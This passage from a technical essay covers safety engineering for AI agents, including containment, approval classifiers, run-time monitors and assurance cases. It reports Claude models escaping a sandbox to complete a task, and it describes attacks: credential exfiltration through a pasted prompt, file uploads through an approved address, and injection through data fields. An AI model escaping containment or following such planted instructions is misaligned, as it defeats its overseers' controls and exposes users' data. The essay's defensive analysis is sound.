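Some rules reduce an agent's usefulness much more. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocks any change it can't find a way to undo. A person lists in advance which tool reverses which, and the gate looks for a complete sequence of steps back. Average scores for completing tasks rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and job, and often fell for the more capable models. For gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks, the score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers often want an irreversible action, and the gate blocks it anyway. *POLAR* didn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

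### Containment and how it has failed

Containment restricts what an agent can do, so it works even when nobody recognises an action as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several methods in addition to sandboxes and network limits. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can't reach most of the user's files. The user's passwords and keys stay outside it, and the agent gets a temporary, limited-permission token that Anthropic can cancel separately. Cowork can also open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them.

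Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why the sandbox is needed. An Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes would have found none, because the instruction came from the user. A network limit would have stopped the transfer whoever asked for it, and unlike auto mode's hard denials, it doesn't depend on a model's interpretation.

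Containment has had its own failures, and Anthropic reports several:

- **A leak through an approved address.** Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could supply an attacker's account key and tell the agent to upload the user's files to that account. The filter checked only the destination, so it let the files through. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own token.
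- **Code that ran too early.** Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run as soon as a developer opened the project.
- **An agent that got out.** Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to complete a task.
- **Reduced visibility.** The virtual machine that contains the agent also keeps out the security software that companies use to watch their computers.

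Widely used components such as virtual machines held up in these incidents, while the network filter Anthropic wrote itself failed. All of these failures are systematic. The network filter would have let the same upload through every time, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands would mean little. It is more useful to list the routes the filter closes and the evidence that no others exist. The filter's advantage over a classifier is that engineers can find the fault, correct it and test the correction, as Anthropic did.

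Containment also leaves the agent free to damage whatever is inside the boundary. If a company gives an agent a folder to work in, the agent can ruin that folder, and the only protection is being able to undo the damage. *Parallax* describes a system that saves the current state before any destructive action so that it can restore it. Plant engineers would call this mitigation, because it limits the consequences after prevention has failed.

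### A simple monitor with the last word

The backup design in TR 5469 resembles run-time assurance, an older pattern in control engineering. One well-known form is the simplex architecture. In this pattern, the monitor and the backup controller must both be simple enough to verify. The monitor must also hand control to the backup before the complex component puts the system in a state the backup can't recover from.

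Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second, and the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The robot needs 1 metre to stop from full speed. If a monitor checks the distance to the nearest wall ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes once the wall is within 1.2 metres. Engineers have to verify the distance sensor, the calculation and the brakes, but not the learned controller, however erratic it is. The functional layer that Bensalem and colleagues propose works similarly, adjusting an unsafe command as little as possible or bringing the robot to a safe stop.

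An approval classifier can override the agent, but like the agent, it is a complex learned component that nobody can verify. Both belong under a monitor made of ordinary code. Codex partly reverses this order because its learned reviewer can grant exceptions to the sandbox. Anthropic identifies a similar weakness in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can let a command run outside it.

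The pattern also helps with jobs that are unsafe to interrupt. In the earlier example, an agent moves customer records in batches, and blocking it halfway leaves both databases incomplete. A monitor could allow the agent to delete the originals only after ordinary code has confirmed that every record is in the new database and matches its original. Until then, the old database remains complete, so stopping at any step is safe even if the classifier was wrong to object.

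Run-time assurance requires a recovery action and a checkable limit beyond which that action no longer works. Neither exists for an email the agent has already sent.

### One deletion in a layered design

Suppose a user asks the example company's agent to remove inactive customers from the production database. The agent counts anyone who hasn't paid for six months as inactive, which includes customers who pay once a year. It proposes a command that would delete 40,000 of two million records.

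1. **Credentials.** The agent's login can delete customer records but can't remove the whole table or touch the backups. The command is within these limits.
2. **Fixed rule.** Code blocks any deletion of more than 5 percent of the table. This one is 2 percent, so it passes.
3. **Classifier.** The user asked for the removal of inactive customers and the command appears to do that. The classifier allows it, which is a miss.
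4. **Reversible deletion.** The database moves the records to a holding area for 30 days instead of erasing them. The agent's login can't empty the holding area.
5. **Detection and recovery.** That night, an ordinary program compares the deleted customers with current subscriptions and reports thousands of matches. An engineer restores the records.

To estimate the total protection, suppose that the credentials and the fixed rule stop half of all dangerous deletions. They stop the most blatant ones, so the rest are harder for the classifier, which misses 30 percent of them instead of 11 percent. Together these layers let through 15 percent of dangerous deletions, which is a reduction by a factor of about 7. Multiplying the factor of 2 from the credentials and the rule by the classifier's published factor of 9 would overstate the reduction as a factor of 18.

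To reach 3,650, detection and recovery can fail at most once in about 550 harmful deletions. That is a factor of about 550, and plant engineers allow only 10 for ordinary equipment, so by their rules the company would have to build this part as a safety system. It could use established methods, because the holding area and the nightly comparison are conventional software. Engineers can also test them by deleting and restoring sample records as often as they like.

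None of these recovery measures help if the agent emails the customer list to an outsider. The company's only protections against that are the classifier and any limits it has set on the agent's access to data and the network.

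## Building an assurance case for the gate

The layered design for deletions depends on estimates, such as that the classifier misses 30 percent of what reaches it and that the recovery step fails at most once in 550 deletions. If the company wants customers or insurers to rely on the design, it has to give them reasons to believe those numbers. Safety engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, often called a safety case when it concerns safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). ISO/PAS 8800 now calls for a similar argument from developers who use machine learning in cars.

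### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Suppose the company wants to show that its nightly comparison catches wrongly deleted customers in time:

| Part | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | States what the company wants others to accept | Engineers restore every wrongly deleted subscriber within 30 days |
| Context | Fixes what the claim covers | The production customer database and the current comparison program |
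| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The program lists deleted customers who have subscriptions, and an engineer checks the list each morning |
| Evidence | Gives results that others can inspect | Records of 200 trial deletions and restorations |
| Assumption | Names something the case accepts without proof | The subscription records are correct |
| Defeater | Gives a reason the argument might fail | The program could stop running without anyone noticing |

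The trial results don't show that the program runs every night, so the claim could be false even if the results are accurate. The company could answer this defeater with an alarm that sounds when no list arrives, narrow the claim, or record the defeater as an accepted weakness.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents an assurance case as a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller claims together support a larger one. Circles refer to evidence, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support. The main claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom, so if a test is flawed, a reader can trace upwards from it to every claim that depends on it.

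### What AMLAS requires

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a method for building such a case around a machine-learned component. They developed it at the University of York. It has six stages, each of which ends with a section of the argument:

| Stage | What developers must produce | For a gate on deletions |
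| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the learned component has to meet | Stop deletions that the user did not authorise |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they match the hazard | A maximum miss rate that holds however users word their requests |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and results of checks on them | Dangerous deletions of every kind in the hazard analysis |
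| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The chosen model and its instructions, with a reason for each revision |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have never seen, and a log of how the testers kept it from them | A test by people who did not write the instructions |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system, and a log of the errors to expect from the model | Trial jobs on a copy of the database |

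In the second stage, developers must turn what people mean into something measurable. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between the two a "semantic gap" and warn that it is very hard to write a complete set of requirements for a system that operates in an open environment. This problem is especially acute for a gate that judges consent.

The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness quickly becomes hard to achieve. In one example, a model has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Developers who can't cover them all have to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

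Verification data, which the developers must not have access to, should include realistic cases that are likely to make the model fail.

The method covers only the learned component and explicitly assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system gave that component the right safety requirements. If they overlooked a way to delete records without going through the gate, even a flawless AMLAS case would leave that route open.

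AMLAS also focuses on models that developers train on labelled examples before use. A company that buys a gate built on a general-purpose language model can't produce much of the evidence for stages 3 and 4 itself, because the vendor holds the training data and the record of design decisions.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used AMLAS to write a safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds that the car is less than four seconds from hitting something, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of the "safety cage", rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

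The main safety requirement was that SMIRK should brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. Borg and colleagues derived measurable limits from it. Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 new images:

| Requirement | Limit in the test report | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
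| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector needed the safety cage to meet the limit on false detections, but the cage increased the misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The engineers then tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, but two still ended in collisions. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. Both counted as passes because the requirement was to brake, not to avoid the collision.

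Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but their published results contain some strong defeaters. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but the test report applies a limit of 3 percent. SMIRK's measured rate was 2.3 percent, which is within the test report's limit but exceeds the specification's.

Another defeater is that adding the safety cage led to many more misses of construction workers. All those test images contain only three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. With the cage, the number of misses rose from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman, from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child (most of them far away), and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. The training images included no construction worker, so the cage probably rejected him as an anomaly.

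All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. If the worker appears in about a third of the close images, as he does in the whole set, SMIRK missed him there more than 8 percent of the time, above the 7 percent limit. The overall average of 3.2 percent does not show this problem. Borg and colleagues did check the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group. SMIRK also missed 22 percent of pedestrians who were only partly in view, a weakness Borg and colleagues recorded in their log of expected errors.

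Outsiders can find these problems because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, data and results. If a vendor had reported only the average, its customers would have had no reason to ask about construction workers.

The case also depends on assumptions that few real roads meet. SMIRK operates in clear daylight on country roads, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. All simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature. The case excludes attacks, and its hazard analysis relies on a driver who can brake if SMIRK doesn't. Borg and colleagues say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Even for this limited system, AMLAS required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

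### A draft case for deletions

The top claim in a case for an approval classifier could be "missed dangerous actions of class X occur less than Y times per year in environment Z". Suppose the example company lets its agents into the production database only for maintenance jobs, and requires each request to list the records the agent may change. The agents then propose about ten unauthorised deletions a year, instead of one dangerous action a day.

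The company still tolerates one permanent loss in ten years. If its recovery system reverses nine out of ten wrongful deletions, one a year can get past the gate. Here X is the unauthorised deletion of customer records, Y is one, and Z is these maintenance jobs, with named versions of the agent and the gate. The top claim then needs six supporting claims:

| Subject | Supporting claim |
| --- | --- |
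| Coverage | At least 98% of unauthorised deletions reach the classifier |
| Miss rate | The classifier allows at most 6.5% of those it judges |
| Robustness | That rate holds for any wording, and outsiders cannot influence the agent or the classifier |
| Behaviour after a block | The agent tries another unauthorised deletion after at most 20% of blocks, and stopping a job loses no data |
| Change control | Nobody changes the agent, the gate or the database without repeating the relevant tests |
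| Monitoring | The company finds out promptly if any of these claims stops being true |

Retries raise the 6.5 percent miss rate to an 8 percent chance that a deletion eventually gets through. Adding the 2 percent of deletions that bypass the classifier brings the expected number that get through to 0.98 a year, just below the limit.

Uncertainty about the separate figures also adds up. If the company is 95 percent confident in each of four figures (the ten proposals, the coverage, the miss rate and the retry rate), its confidence in the top claim may be as low as 80 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, it could aim for 98.75 percent in each. A test of the 6.5 percent miss rate would then need 66 dangerous examples without a miss, instead of 45.

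The evidence for coverage would be the database's permissions and a list of every program that can delete records. The strongest defeater is a route to deletion that nobody listed, such as a settings file that the agent can edit and that another program applies to the database. This resembles the gap that Ji and colleagues found in Claude Code. The company could address this defeater by making the database refuse any deletion that doesn't carry the gate's approval for that exact command. Engineers could then compare the database's log with the gate's approvals, and one deletion without a matching approval would refute the coverage claim.

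The published evidence on miss rates comes close to 6.5 percent but doesn't establish it. Claude Code's classifier missed 8 percent of unauthorised actions when requests stated their limits, in a small test on other kinds of chores. The company would need its own examples, and the strongest defeater is that those examples might hide a group like SMIRK's construction workers. For instance, the gate might handle wrong dates well but usually miss deletions that confuse two customers with the same name. The company could address this by listing the likely kinds of mistake and testing each one separately. Five kinds would require 225 clean examples, 45 of each. Two people should label each example independently and then settle any disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30 percent fewer errors when specialists resolved their disagreements by discussion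 instead of by majority vote.

Robustness covers both ordinary variation and attacks. Testers can reword requests, lengthen conversations and check that the gate's answers stay the same. Red-team results are also evidence, but they can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried, and that possibility is the strongest defeater here. The company could instead keep text written by outsiders away from the agent during these jobs. That includes the customer records, because a customer could type instructions into an address field. If the agent receives only identification numbers, dates and payment status, the robustness claim depends mainly on ordinary software that engineers can inspect.

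Evidence about the agent's behaviour after a block would come from complete test sessions with the gate on. The main defeater is that a new agent may be more persistent than the one tested. The simplest answer is to end the job after the first block and refer it to a person. If this eliminates retries, the classifier can miss 8 percent instead of 6.5, and 95 percent confidence requires 36 clean examples instead of 45. This approach requires each job to be safe to interrupt, which engineers can check by stopping trial jobs at every step.

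AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioned policies and logs that reveal tampering, so that investigators can reconstruct which rules applied to a decision. These records are useful evidence, but they might miss a change that a vendor makes to a hosted model without telling its customers. A contract could fix the version and require notice of changes. The company could also run a set of known cases every night and suspend deletions if any answer differs, although this would catch only changes that affect those cases.

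Monitoring the gate in use provides the slowest evidence. If one unauthorised deletion a year gets past the gate on average, the company has a 37 percent chance of seeing none in the first year. It would need three years without one to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one a year. Counting attempts gives a faster warning. If agents propose ten unauthorised deletions a year on average, there is only about a 1 percent chance of four or more in a given month, so four in a month would be a good reason to suspend the jobs and investigate.

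The strongest defeater for monitoring is that the company may not notice what the gate misses. To answer this, the company could use ordinary code to compare every deletion with the list in the original request. It could also plant known bad deletions in a copy of the database to check that the monitoring finds them.

### The dispute over safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues argue that most published safety cases for advanced AI fall short of safety engineering practice. They are at the University of York, and one of them, Habli, also co-wrote AMLAS. Their main objection is that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to judge whether a finished model is safe to release, relying on tests that failed to find dangerous behaviour. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system.

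They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test planes didn't crash. They also find faults in the arguments themselves. For example, one published template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise partly anticipated their main objection. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers on AI safety cases, deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions but said others could adapt it to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the whole life of a system. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but consider the treatment too thin, because a decision early in training can determine which risks remain at release.

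Other critics doubt that safety cases help at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's judgement, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections describe badly made safety cases. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", which means writing a document to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues add that a proper case gathers evidence throughout development and continues after release.

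This reply defends the method but doesn't fully answer the concern about incentives. A company that wants to release a product has a reason to write a persuasive case, whatever the textbook requires. Naming the strongest defeater for each claim helps only if someone without that incentive checks whether the company did choose the strongest ones.

Design decisions are also weaker evidence for a learned gate than for an aircraft. A sensible change can fail, as when Anthropic reworded its classifier's instructions, so only tests can show whether a new version works. The assurance case should still include such attempts to show which remedies failed.

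Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. A claim about unauthorised deletions is much easier to check, because a database records each deletion and an auditor can compare that record with the user's request.

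### What an independent assessor can establish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. Those arguments concern catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models, not the approval classifier in Claude Code, but anyone assessing a gate would face limits similar to METR's.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles an assurance case. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, several with supporting claims, and lists ways the assessment could be wrong. It draws on how Anthropic trained the models as well as on tests, which partly provides what Feakins and colleagues want.

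In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. If safety depends on limited capabilities, a more capable model could invalidate Anthropic's conclusion even if every safeguard still works as before.

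They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An assessor can therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its claims, but they couldn't check that evidence against the underlying records. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

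An assessor can also get a developer to revise its case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. METR (2026) published this finding in May with an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

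Greater access doesn't necessarily let the public check more. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't examine. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

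An assessor with similar access to data about auto mode could settle some open questions. For example, they could use Anthropic's unpublished flagging rates to calculate whether serious harm is less common per session in auto mode than under manual approval. They could also rerun the classifier on the stored dangerous actions, check the labels and look for groups of users with unusually high miss rates. But Anthropic's records wouldn't reveal harmful actions that neither the user nor the monitoring had detected. To estimate how many there were, the assessor would have to take a random sample of approved actions and investigate what each one did.
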